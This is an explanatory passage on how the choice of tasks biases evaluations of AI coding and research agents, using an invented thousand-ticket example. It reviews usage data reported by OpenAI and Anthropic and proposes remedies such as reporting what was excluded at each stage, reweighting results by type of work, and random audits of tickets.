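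In both model families, agents tended to succeed when the change was less spread out and the code less central. Google's two limits therefore probably raise scores, though the study can't show by how many points. One benchmark, FEA-Bench, supplies 56% of the tasks and strongly influences the combined result.

PACE-Bench found almost no relationship between success and the size of a change, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the other result. Most of its changes are large, so it provides little evidence about the difference between a 40-line change and a 400-line one. With only 43 tasks, it could also have missed a moderate effect. The uncertainty range for the correlation between success and the number of changed lines is −0.40 to +0.27.

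### Work that only a person can judge

At Google and Meta, a change without a suitable test could not become a task. A person has to review the results to learn how agents do on such work, and METR has twice compared human judgement with automatic tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). Code that did its main job often still wasn't ready to use because it lacked tests of its own, broke formatting rules or had other quality problems.

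According to The Decoder, the reviewers in METR's 2026 study were maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR found that these maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. If that held generally, a 60% score on the tests would mean about 30% by maintainers' standards.

This drop comes from the grading, not the choice of tasks, but it can be mistaken for selection bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent passes the tests on 60% of kept tasks, and that reviewers accept 25% of its attempts at work without tests. The gap is 35 points. If the same reviewers would accept only 30% of its attempts at the kept tasks, the choice of tasks accounts for just 5 of those points, and the change of grading standard accounts for the other 30.

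METR also notes that the agents had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human developer would, and it doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what they can do. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of work. The two studies do imply that a score based on tests will overestimate how often people accept an agent's results on work without tests, even if that work is no harder.

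There is some evidence that the work may also be harder. METR's researchers read through agents' attempts and found that models often couldn't tell whether a solution was correct unless they had tests or another easy way to check it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when it had to use queries sparingly. A ticket that nobody can grade automatically may leave an agent with the same problem. But an agent can sometimes check work that has no automatic grader, for example by running a script to see that it works. Automatic grading also doesn't always help the agent check its work, because a hidden test gives it no feedback.

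Evaluators can include work without automatic tests if they are willing to have people review the attempts. In METR's experiment with its own issues, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade an attempt, and the correlation between their scores was about 0.9. Contractors took eight minutes and agreed with each other much less. The reviews therefore have to come from people who know the code, and automatic tests save these people time.

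### Work that needs the cluster

None of these comparisons covers work on a company's training cluster, where a ticket's exclusion from an evaluation is especially poor evidence that the ticket is hard. In a test environment without a cluster, any agent would fail the ticket about the stalled training run, but that failure wouldn't show how well it would do with an engineer's access.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the permissions of the engineers who fixed a set of past cluster faults, recreating those faults, and comparing its success on them with its success on faults of similar length elsewhere. This would take a lot of work, since a process that hangs occasionally on some machines is hard to reproduce on demand. It could also be dangerous, because an agent with real permissions could stop other people's jobs.

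Some features of cluster work should make it harder for agents. Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which METR's tasks are more forgiving than real ones: the environment rarely changes by itself, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and no other agents are involved. A shared cluster can be difficult in all four respects. But the estimate of 8 points per property is an average over all 16, so it doesn't show how much these four matter.

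Agents can do some tasks that need special hardware. METR's RE-Bench set has seven machine learning problems that need high-end AI chips, which METR supplied. The o3 model succeeded 40% of the time on these, compared with 65% on METR's larger set of mixed software tasks. The gap could easily be due to length, because each RE-Bench problem takes an expert about eight hours, far longer than most tasks in the larger set. Working on RE-Bench problems also involves only a few chips that nobody else is using, which is much simpler than finding a fault among thousands of shared machines.

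Other features could make cluster work easier for agents. Training runs continuously produce logs and measurements, which agents can read much faster than people. OpenAI reports that its agents are good at troubleshooting its infrastructure, and by its estimates they succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at launching them. A single success rate therefore can't describe all the work that needs the cluster.

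The thousand-ticket example assumed that Model 1 would solve 25% of the tickets that need the cluster. If it solved 79% instead, which is OpenAI's estimate for monitoring training runs, its success rate on all work would rise from 41.5% to 52.3%. Its evaluation score would barely change, because the evaluators kept only four of these tickets, so the bias would fall from 21.4 points to 11.6.

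## What records of real use show about the work mix

The thousand invented tickets came with known proportions, such as 30% self-contained and 20% that need the cluster, but a real company has to find out what its work consists of before anyone can say how badly an evaluation represents it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data on the automation of AI research comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens in practice. They propose tracking metrics such as how researchers divide their time. Anthropic likewise argues in *When AI builds itself* that direct evidence from inside the companies is needed to show how much AI speeds up AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some evidence of this kind.

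### A list of what AI researchers do

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. The entry closest to an AI researcher lists 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That task covers nearly everything an AI engineer does, so it can't distinguish a well-defined bug fix from a cluster fault.

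Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of tasks. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiled more than 60 tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories. It wanted to reduce the risk of "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The table's descriptions follow OpenAI's summary of the list. The last column is an inference from how evaluators choose tasks, and comes from neither Epoch nor OpenAI.

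| Category | What it covers | Does it yield tickets with tests? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Almost never, since nobody learns what the other choice would have produced |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Seldom, since a person has to judge them |
| Build | Code and datasets | Often for code, less often for datasets |
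| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Often a ticket when something breaks, seldom a test |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Sometimes, if the answer is a number or a known cause |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Almost never |

One episode can span several categories. In the invented example of the stalled training run, the engineer's two days of diagnosis belonged to Run, her timeout to Build, and her talk with the other team to Communicate. Pull-request tasks would come almost entirely from Build. Evaluators can include other categories if they accept more expensive grading. For instance, OpenAI's 41 research bugs test part of Analyze.

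Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task, on this scale:

| Level | Part played by AI |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Not used |
| 1 | Marginal: occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
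| 5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch describes its ratings as quite subjective and invites corrections to the list. The list's lack of weights is a bigger problem for measuring selection bias. Epoch split a task in two if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and went into more detail on tasks that require "taste" because people disagree about those. The number of tasks in a category therefore reflects how Epoch divided it, and is a poor measure of how much time researchers spend on it. If AI could do two-thirds of the tasks on the list, that might be far more or far less than two-thirds of the work.

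The weights would also change as AI improved. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of her time on code and 40% on deciding what to run, and agents succeed at 80% of the coding tasks and 20% of the decisions. Weighted by her hours, their overall success rate is 56%. If the agents then cut her coding time by three-quarters, code takes up only 27% of her remaining hours, and their overall success rate falls to 36% even though they do each kind of work as well as before. A company that wants to compare scores over several years would have to decide whether to measure the work mix by the hours people spend or by the results they produce.

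### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In its September 2026 account of research acceleration, OpenAI sorted the output of its research staff's coding agents into Epoch's categories. It measured the output in tokens, the fragments of text a model writes. In January, research and infrastructure code dominated. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

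An evaluation made from pull requests would have covered the main use in January fairly well, but it would have missed two of the uses that grew most. How much of the work it would have missed is harder to estimate, because token counts are a poor measure of work. An agent that watches a training run for a week may write a great deal, most of which would have taken a person little time, while a one-sentence decision to cancel the run could matter more than anything else that month.

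These figures also cover only the work that people gave to agents. Planning might have a small share because researchers do little of it, or because they do it themselves. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and agents taking on bounded pieces of it. That resembles what Anthropic's staff said about delegation.

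By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday. They accounted for about three-quarters of total working time, so a breakdown of that time would look very different if it left them out.

### Requests with a traceable outcome

OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeeded, using an AI classifier to examine the tasks researchers had requested. It grouped the tasks by estimates of how long a person would have needed. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths.

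The figures include only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Requiring every evaluation task to have a test has a similar effect, because both rules select work whose result someone can check. Records of real use may therefore share one of the biases they might seem to correct.

The exclusion could raise or lower the success rate. A researcher might give up on the agent and write the code herself, or get a useful answer and close the window, without leaving a clear sign of the outcome. If, to use invented numbers, the classifier found an outcome for 60% of tasks and agents succeeded at 70% of those, Manski's method would put the success rate on all requests between 42% and 82%. OpenAI doesn't state the share of tasks it left out.

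It also dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This probably removed some of the longest tasks, at least early in the year, since OpenAI says researchers have handed over more long tasks over time.

Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help. Evaluations usually leave the agent alone, so they measure something closer to the unassisted success rate. But an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. The researcher may have stepped in because she changed her mind about what she wanted or saw a quicker way.

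### Fewer requests for technical help

OpenAI's anecdotal evidence on infrastructure suggests that agents aren't necessarily worse at work that needs the cluster. Colleagues report that agents "excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure". Several teams have held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels have also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people.

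The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. We would expect more experiments to bring more requests for help, so the decline in requests is more striking than it first appears.

The fall in questions still doesn't show that agents could handle a ticket like the stalled training run. Many office-hours questions are probably about using the infrastructure correctly, such as why a job won't start, and an agent can often answer those from the code and the error message. Faults in the infrastructure itself may be rarer and harder. The fall also doesn't show that the agents' answers were right, although researchers would presumably have come back if they were often wrong.

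The decline also matters for evaluations built from these records. Problems that an agent solves quickly no longer enter the pool, as may have happened with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, so the remaining posts are more likely to be about problems it couldn't solve. Tasks drawn from the 2026 channel would be harder than the infrastructure problems researchers actually had, and this bias would grow as agents improved. A company could avoid it by also sampling tasks from the agents' session logs.

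### Time horizons in real use and in benchmarks

OpenAI grouped its success rates by task length, so a time horizon can be estimated from them, but comparing it with METR's could be misleading. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that agents working alone succeeded at 80% of the research tasks that would take a person 15 minutes, and at a smaller share of longer ones. Their 80% time horizon would be 15 minutes, which seems very short next to the benchmark horizons of many hours that METR has reported for recent models.

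Much of that contrast would come from the success rate used. METR's best-known horizons are for 50% success, and its 80% horizons are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If success on OpenAI's research tasks fell with length at the same rate, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes.

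Counting unaided successes in real use also means counting each intervention as a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded alone. If an agent would complete 80% of some group of tasks alone, but researchers step in during a quarter of the sessions regardless of how well it is doing, its rate of unaided success would be only 60%.

The two kinds of horizon also use different measures of human time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them, whereas OpenAI had to estimate. If the estimates are noisy, the 15-minute group will include some tasks that take hours, which agents fail more often, and the longest group will include some short tasks, which agents pass more often. Success will then seem to fall more slowly with task length than it does, which tends to shorten an 80% horizon and can lengthen a 50% one.

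The estimates also depend on who is assumed to do the work. On METR's own internal issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a 15-minute task could take a contractor between 75 minutes and four and a half hours. The times METR uses for its horizons are closer to the contractors' times.

Finally, researchers chose which tasks to request, which probably lengthens the horizon because people tend to delegate tasks they expect the agent to complete. The classifier could judge only some of those tasks, which could lengthen or shorten the horizon. A short horizon in records of real use would therefore be weak evidence that agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, since the differences in measurement could produce a large gap by themselves.

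### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the companies allocate computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic created the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch's scale.

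According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* also reports that the index draws on work records, including Slack and other documentation.

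This sampling frame is much broader than a list of merged pull requests. It can include discussions that never led to code, faults that someone diagnosed in a chat thread, and work that people did without AI, which OpenAI's figures on agent use leave out. It still omits anything that nobody wrote down, such as conversations over lunch. Even so, of the published records, it probably comes closest to describing an AI company's whole work mix.

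Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, so people were still directing Claude closely on about two-thirds of it. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

The 26% index can't be read as the success rate that an unbiased evaluation would give, because a success rate needs a count of attempts. If researchers let Claude lead 30 tasks out of 100 and it completes 26 of them with supervision, its success rate as leader is 87%. If they let it try all 100 and have to take over 74, its success rate is 26%. The index would be 26% in both cases. Researchers may also keep Claude from leading work that it could do, because they don't trust it yet or because a mistake would have serious consequences.

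Work that Claude leads isn't unaided either, since a person supervises and corrects it. The highest level demands more than a typical evaluation does. Mint describes an AI at that level as identifying a problem, working out what to do, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it, all without people. In a pull-request evaluation, somebody has already found the problem and written a description of the change. A model could therefore pass every task in such an evaluation while its company recorded no autonomous work.

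The share also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, and those took an hour each while the other 74 took four hours each, it would have led only 8% of the hours. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when the person stops assembling the pieces and only supervises. If many tasks are close to that point, a modest improvement in Claude's ability could raise the share a great deal.

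The ratings may also be unreliable, because Claude both gathered the evidence and judged its own contribution. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data, and have them monitor metrics like these.

### One model with three time horizons

The clearest example of how much the source of the tasks matters comes from a single model. Anthropic (2026) studied a sample of conversations from November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each conversation, Claude answered a standard set of questions, including how complex the task was and whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic then compared success with the time a person would have needed.

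| Where the tasks came from | Length at which Claude succeeds half the time |
| --- | --- |
| METR's benchmark | 2 hours |
| Claude's API, which businesses mostly use to build it into their own software | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai, the consumer chat service | about 19 hours |

Anthropic says real use makes the model look better partly because users bring tasks they are more confident will work, which it calls a form of selection bias. This effect can be large. Suppose a model would solve only 30% of all eight-hour tasks, and users can guess correctly 70% of the time whether it will solve a given one. If they bring only the tasks they expect it to solve, it will succeed on half of them. Its 50% horizon in the usage data would then be eight hours, even though it would fail 70% of all tasks of that length.

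The other reason is that users can break a complex task into steps and correct the model along the way. Suppose a task has four steps, and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Working alone, it completes the task 24% of the time. If a user checks each step and lets the model retry once after a failure, its chance on each step rises to 91%, and it completes the task 69% of the time. This improvement is real and doesn't depend on which tasks people chose, but the success rate now reflects the user's ability as well as the model's.

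Splitting tasks can affect the records in another way. If a user works through the four steps in separate conversations, the data may contain four short tasks and no long one. A breakdown of the work mix would then overstate the share of small, self-contained jobs, because people had split up larger ones before bringing them to the model.

Human help during the conversation may explain much of the difference between the API and Claude.ai. In a chat, a person reads each answer and can object, whereas a business that calls the model from its own software may have nobody watching. Anthropic also describes API tasks as typically more challenging. The company expects tasks to move from the chat service to the API as they become more reliable. This would favour the API's success rate, so the API's shorter horizon suggests that human help or task difficulty currently matters more.

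Both usage figures also differ from METR's in method and subject matter. Anthropic fitted a straight line to average success rates for whole O\*NET tasks, whereas METR fits a curve to attempts at individual tasks. Anthropic also did not time programmers doing the work. The conversations covered more than software, with computer and mathematical tasks making up about a third of those on Claude.ai and nearly half of the API traffic. The ninefold gap between 2 and 19 hours is therefore much too large to attribute to users' choice of tasks alone.

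The study also contains some evidence on how much the weights matter. Anthropic counted the share of each occupation's tasks that appeared in Claude's usage, then adjusted it for Claude's success rate, how often workers do each task and how long it takes. After the adjustment, software developers looked relatively less affected by AI, while data entry keyers and radiologists looked much more affected. So a list of the tasks people use Claude for overstates how much of a software developer's job it can do. But the adjustment combines success, frequency and length, so it doesn't show which of them lowered the figure for developers.

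### What outsiders get to see

Each of these records has its own selection bias. If OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's usage study agreed, that would only weakly confirm either one, because both leave out the jobs that nobody thought worth giving to an AI. Anthropic's index can include those jobs, but it measures who did the work, so it can't provide the missing success rates.

Outside researchers can avoid some of these problems if a company gives them access to internal data and staff, as Anthropic did when METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff told METR that AI was advancing research mainly by assisting people,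 not by making fully autonomous contributions, which fits the large "collaborates" share in Anthropic's index.

Even with that access, METR's estimate has the same weakness as filtered evaluations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones. In Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them.

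Companies also choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but competitors could probably use details of which research tasks AI now does well. The evidence most relevant to the work mix may therefore be the least likely to become public, whether it would make agents look better or worse.

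## How to measure and correct the bias

The easiest remedy is for a company to publish how it chose its tasks, since it only has to write down what it did. Reweighting the results by type of work takes more effort because someone has to classify the tickets that the evaluators rejected. A random audit, in which agents attempt a random sample of all tickets, requires staff time and access to internal systems, but it is the only one of the three that shows how agents do on the rejected work.

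### Publishing the count at every stage

Reports of clinical trials usually include a flow diagram, as the CONSORT reporting guidelines recommend. The diagram shows how many patients the researchers considered, how many they excluded and why, and how many dropped out before the analysis. If the researchers excluded most older patients, readers know not to rely on the result for older people.

Evaluators could publish the same kind of diagram. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, come close to this. They turned a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents into a benchmark called CropChat, and reported these losses:

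| Stage | What remained | Reasons for removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded conversations | 5,851 conversations | |
| Mechanical rules | 3,805 conversations | Licence (964), missing or unsupported transcript (920), unreachable repository (156), no user message (6) |
| Grouping of related code changes | 2,708 groups | |
| At least one conversation contributed to the code | 1,315 groups, later split into 1,367 | No confirmed contribution (1,393) |
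| Two AI calls found the same suitable piece of work | 356 pieces of work | Found by only one call (159), or nothing suitable |
| Further mechanical checks | 338 | Too many conversations (13), size (3), duplicates (2) |
| Working test environment | 337 | Could not be built (1) |
| Checks on the description, code quality and tests | 242 tasks | Failed one of the checks |

Each task draws on 1.17 conversations on average, so only about 5% of the conversations reached the benchmark. Why conversations were excluded matters more than how many were excluded. About a third failed the mechanical rules, mostly because of their licence or file format, which probably has little to do with how hard the work was.

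The step that searched for suitable work is more likely to cause bias. More than 1,000 of the 1,367 groups yielded nothing at that step. Its rules exclude small edits, documentation changes, and work that needs outside credentials or hardware that evaluators can't reproduce. Excluding small edits and excluding hardware-dependent work could push the score in opposite directions, so a single total for the step isn't enough to measure the bias.

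Readers can also infer the likely direction of a bias from published selection rules. For CropChat, Lu and colleagues required more than 100 changed lines of code, whereas Google required fewer than 150. In Lu and colleagues' tests, agents did worse on larger changes within a given project, so CropChat's minimum probably lowers scores and Google's maximum probably raises them.

For internal tickets, the company should also report who nominated each one, what it had asked the nominators for, and whether they had already tried an agent on the ticket. It should record every reason for rejecting a ticket, not just the first. The invented ticket about the stalled training run has a vague description, needs the cluster, and has no test for most of the work. If the diagram showed only that it failed the check on descriptions, readers might think it would have been accepted with a better description.

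Reporting doesn't correct the score. Outsiders who knew only the counts for the thousand invented tickets would still have only Manski's range of 14.1% to 91.7%. The diagram also leaves out unrecorded work, because it starts from whatever list the company used. Chan and colleagues warn that companies will probably share strong results voluntarily but could omit weak ones.

### Stating which work a score covers

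A company can also limit what it claims. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmark reports specify the work activity the tasks represent, the setting in which the agent does them, and the product that the graders score. Its list of 18 work activities, derived from the O\*NET database, includes troubleshooting, design and coordination.

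Under this proposal, a score on the rewritten ticket about the stalled run would support only the claim that the agent can add a specified timeout to supplied code so that the code passes hidden tests. The engineer's original job was mostly troubleshooting and some coordination with another team, and the score is not evidence about the agent's ability to do either.

How the agent receives a task's requirements can matter as much as the activity being tested. Across CropChat and a second benchmark that Lu and colleagues built from a company's internal records, 87.6% of tasks include requirements that the developer added or clarified after the opening message. The agent gets all of these requirements at the start, so the score doesn't measure how well it can find out what the developer wants.

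Hua and colleagues' proposal does not cover how tasks are sampled. A company could correctly label its tasks as troubleshooting even if it had kept only the easiest faults.

Shayanfar and colleagues propose checking part of this by comparing benchmarks with a team's own completed changes. The team collects past changes from the projects where it plans to use agents, along with the original requests and any tests. It then measures the spread and centrality of each change, as in their study of public benchmarks, and how much of the change adds code rather than removing it. If many of the team's changes affect heavily used code but few benchmark tasks do, the benchmark underrepresents such changes.

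They advise teams to record changes that lack requests or tests as gaps, because silently excluding them could make the evaluation easier than the real work. They also show that broad labels are a poor substitute for measurement, since the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mostly of bug fixes but differ on all three measures.

The comparison needs a finished code change, so it can't cover the two days of diagnosis or the driver rollback. It also doesn't account for vague requirements or specialist knowledge, so two sets of tasks could match on every measure and still differ in difficulty. Shayanfar and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure in a company.

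### Reweighting by type of work

If a company knows how many tickets of each type it started with, it can correct the mix. It calculates the agent's success rate on the kept tasks in each stratum, then averages those rates using each stratum's share of all tickets:

estimated success rate = sum over strata of (share of all tickets × success rate on kept tasks)

For Model 1 and the thousand invented tickets, this gives:

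| Type of ticket | Share of all tickets | Solved, out of those kept | Contribution to the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contained and tested | 30% | 126 of 180 | 21 points |
| Needs team context | 40% | 14 of 40 | 14 points |
| Needs the cluster | 20% | 1 of 4 | 5 points |
| No automatic check | 10% | None kept | 0 to 10 points |
| All | 100% | 141 of 224 | 40% to 50% |

The estimate is a range because the evaluators excluded every ticket that lacked an automatic check, and the agent could solve anywhere from none to all of those tickets. The range contains the true rate of 41.5% and is well below the raw score of 62.9%.

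However, it leaves out sampling error. The figure for cluster tickets comes from one success in four tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 81%. That uncertainty alone widens the overall range to about 35% to 61%. The tickets that need team context add more uncertainty, because 14 successes in 40 tasks could reflect a true rate from about 21% to 52%.

Reweighting relies most heavily on the strata with the least evidence. Each kept cluster task stands for 50 tickets, while each kept self-contained task stands for fewer than two.

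Reweighting also assumes that kept tickets resemble the dropped ones in the same stratum. That is doubtful for cluster work, since the four kept tickets are probably the ones evaluators could reproduce on a single machine or from saved logs. The assumption can fail for ordinary bugs too. If Model 1 solves 80% of the self-contained tickets that evaluators keep and 55% of those they drop, the reweighted range becomes 43% to 53%, which no longer contains the true rate.

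Google's experiment with a filter that predicted success had the same problem. People had reported all of the bugs, so reweighting by source would not have removed the gap between the bugs the filter kept and those it dropped.

Finer strata make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer tasks in each. People also have to sort the rejected tickets, and they will disagree about some. Jha and colleagues report that when two Meta researchers classified 100 requests by whether tests could check them, they agreed on 85% before discussing the rest. Sorting errors may matter less than the difference between kept and dropped tickets. If the company mislabelled 40 of the 400 team-context tickets as self-contained, the estimate would rise by only 1.4 points.

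### Adding tasks where there are few

A company can make reweighting more reliable by preparing more tasks in the strata that have few. Suppose it prepares 40 cluster tasks instead of four, and Model 1 solves ten. The confidence interval for that stratum narrows to about 13% to 41%, and its contribution to the uncertainty of the overall rate falls from 16 points to 6. Adding 36 self-contained tasks instead would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

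Evaluators can also write tests for work that has none. In 57.9% of CropChat's tasks, the original change didn't touch a test file, so a rule like Google's for human-reported bugs would have excluded those tasks. Lu and colleagues had an AI agent write the tests. Their procedure checks the tests against deliberately broken solutions and another agent's attempt, then revises them if necessary.

This brings in more kinds of work but adds grading errors. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge which solutions were correct. Even the revised tests rejected 34% of one model's correct solutions and 49% of another's, and accepted 24% and 30% of the incorrect ones. Tests that needed no revision may be better, but these error rates are high enough to cancel much of the benefit of a more representative set.

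### A random audit

A company could avoid guessing about the dropped tickets by drawing 100 tickets at random before applying any filter. An agent would attempt each one in the company's real working environment, with the same access as an engineer, and people who know the work would grade the results.

For Model 1, the sampling error would be about 10 points either way, so about 95% of such audits would give a result between 32% and 51%. The filtered evaluation has more than twice as many tasks, but its score is 21 points too high, which makes it about as accurate in this example as a random sample of five tickets.

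An audit of 100 tickets would still miss small biases. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many tickets. The sample would also contain only about 20 cluster tickets and 10 tickets without an automatic check, too few to give a reliable success rate for either type.

Because audits are expensive, a company might run one occasionally and use it to correct later models' scores on the filtered set. This works only if the bias stays the same. In the earlier example, subtracting Model 1's bias of 21.4 points from Model 3's score of 96.1% gives 74.7%, nine points below Model 3's true rate. The company therefore has to repeat the audit as models improve.

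Old tickets are hard to rerun in their original environment. Jha and colleagues explain that Meta typically keeps logs of test failures only briefly, and that strict rules may prohibit running outdated code near live services. It would be easier to select new tickets at random as they arrive and have an agent work on each one alongside the engineer. Companies already use a similar method, shadow deployment, to test agents without showing users the output.

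Jha and colleagues object that the results of shadow deployment aren't reproducible. This is a serious problem for comparing two versions of an agent on the same task, but less so for an audit, because the company can draw a new random sample for the next model. A bigger difficulty is that some work can only be done once. After the engineer restores the old network driver, the agent has no live fault to investigate. The company may have to let the agent try before the engineer on tickets that can wait, and settle for testing it on saved records of urgent ones.

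### Cost, access and unclear outcomes

Grading would take a fair amount of time, but probably not a prohibitive amount. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every ticket, 100 tickets would take 50 hours in total. Google used a less time-consuming arrangement to check whether patches were valid. One reviewer examined each patch and consulted two colleagues on complex cases, according to Rondon and colleagues.

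An AI judge could reduce the cost further. Liu and colleagues report that their judge for PACE-Bench agreed with independent experts 95.2% of the time. But it used acceptance criteria that experts had already audited, and a random ticket has no such criteria.

One attempt per ticket would be enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the record of a successful run may not establish whether another run would produce the same result. On CropChat, three attempts at the same task with the same agent gave mixed results 22.8% of the time. But an audit estimates a rate across many tickets, so this variation largely averages out, and grading a new ticket adds more information than grading a second attempt at an old one.

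Access is harder to arrange safely, because an agent with an engineer's permissions could do serious damage. The company could let it read everything but require an engineer to approve any action that is hard to undo. If the engineer blocks a harmful command, the graders should count that against the agent, or the audit will partly measure the engineer's judgement. If the company decides that some tickets are too dangerous even with approval, it should keep them in the sample as missing results, because replacing them with safer tickets would bring back the selection bias.

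A random draw will include some confidential tickets, such as those about security flaws or unreleased products, but the company doesn't need to publish the tickets. It could instead publish the success rate, the number of tickets drawn, the number it withheld and the grading rules. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measurements only with auditors or key government decision makers. Outside evaluators with internal access could draw the sample, which would prevent the company from trying several samples and choosing the most convenient one.

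Some outcomes will be unclear even to people who know the work, for example when a team abandons a request or nobody finds out why a fault disappeared. Suppose the agent solves 37 of the 100 tickets and fails 51, and the graders can't decide on the other 12. The success rate in the sample is then between 37% and 49%, and sampling error widens this to about 28% to 59%. The whole range is still below the filtered score of 62.9%. If the graders dropped the 12 unclear tickets, they would report 42%, which leaves out the uncertainty and could be biased if the unclear tickets were the harder ones.

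### Google's case against random tickets

Rondon and colleagues are right that random tickets make a poor set for developing an agent. The difference between two audits of 100 tickets has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a company could detect the 22.5-point improvement from Model 1 to Model 2 but not a five-point gain from a new search tool. Engineers need tasks they can rerun with little effort after every change, and they need to be able to learn from a failure what to fix.

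An audit set, used to estimate the agent's real capability, should include some tickets that a development set leaves out. If the agent can't read screenshots, a bug report that depends on one is a poor development task because engineers already know why the agent will fail. The audit should still count that failure, since a person will have to fix the bug. A company can keep both sets, as long as engineers don't tune the agent on the audit tickets.

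Google's researchers compared a random sample of 2,000 bugs with SWE-bench, but they didn't run their agent on those bugs. If they had run it on even 100 of them, they could have estimated the effect of the later filters, though not of the filters the sample had already passed.

### Whether anyone has published such an audit

No AI developer appears to have published a random audit of its own tickets, though some may have done one privately. Lu and colleagues had four engineers review a random sample of 28 tasks made from work on their own company's code. The engineers accepted the task description in all 52 reviews that got as far as judging it. But the sample came from the 56 tasks that had survived selection, so the review supports the quality of those tasks but isn't evidence about the rest of the 375 conversations.

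METR's test on its own repository was closer in method, since it included issues whether or not a test could check them, but it covered only six tasks. Among AI developers, Anthropic may have the best starting point, because its automation index already draws on a broad sample of internal work records. To turn the index into an audit, Anthropic would need to sample new work from the same sources and have Claude attempt all of it, including tasks that staff would normally keep for themselves.
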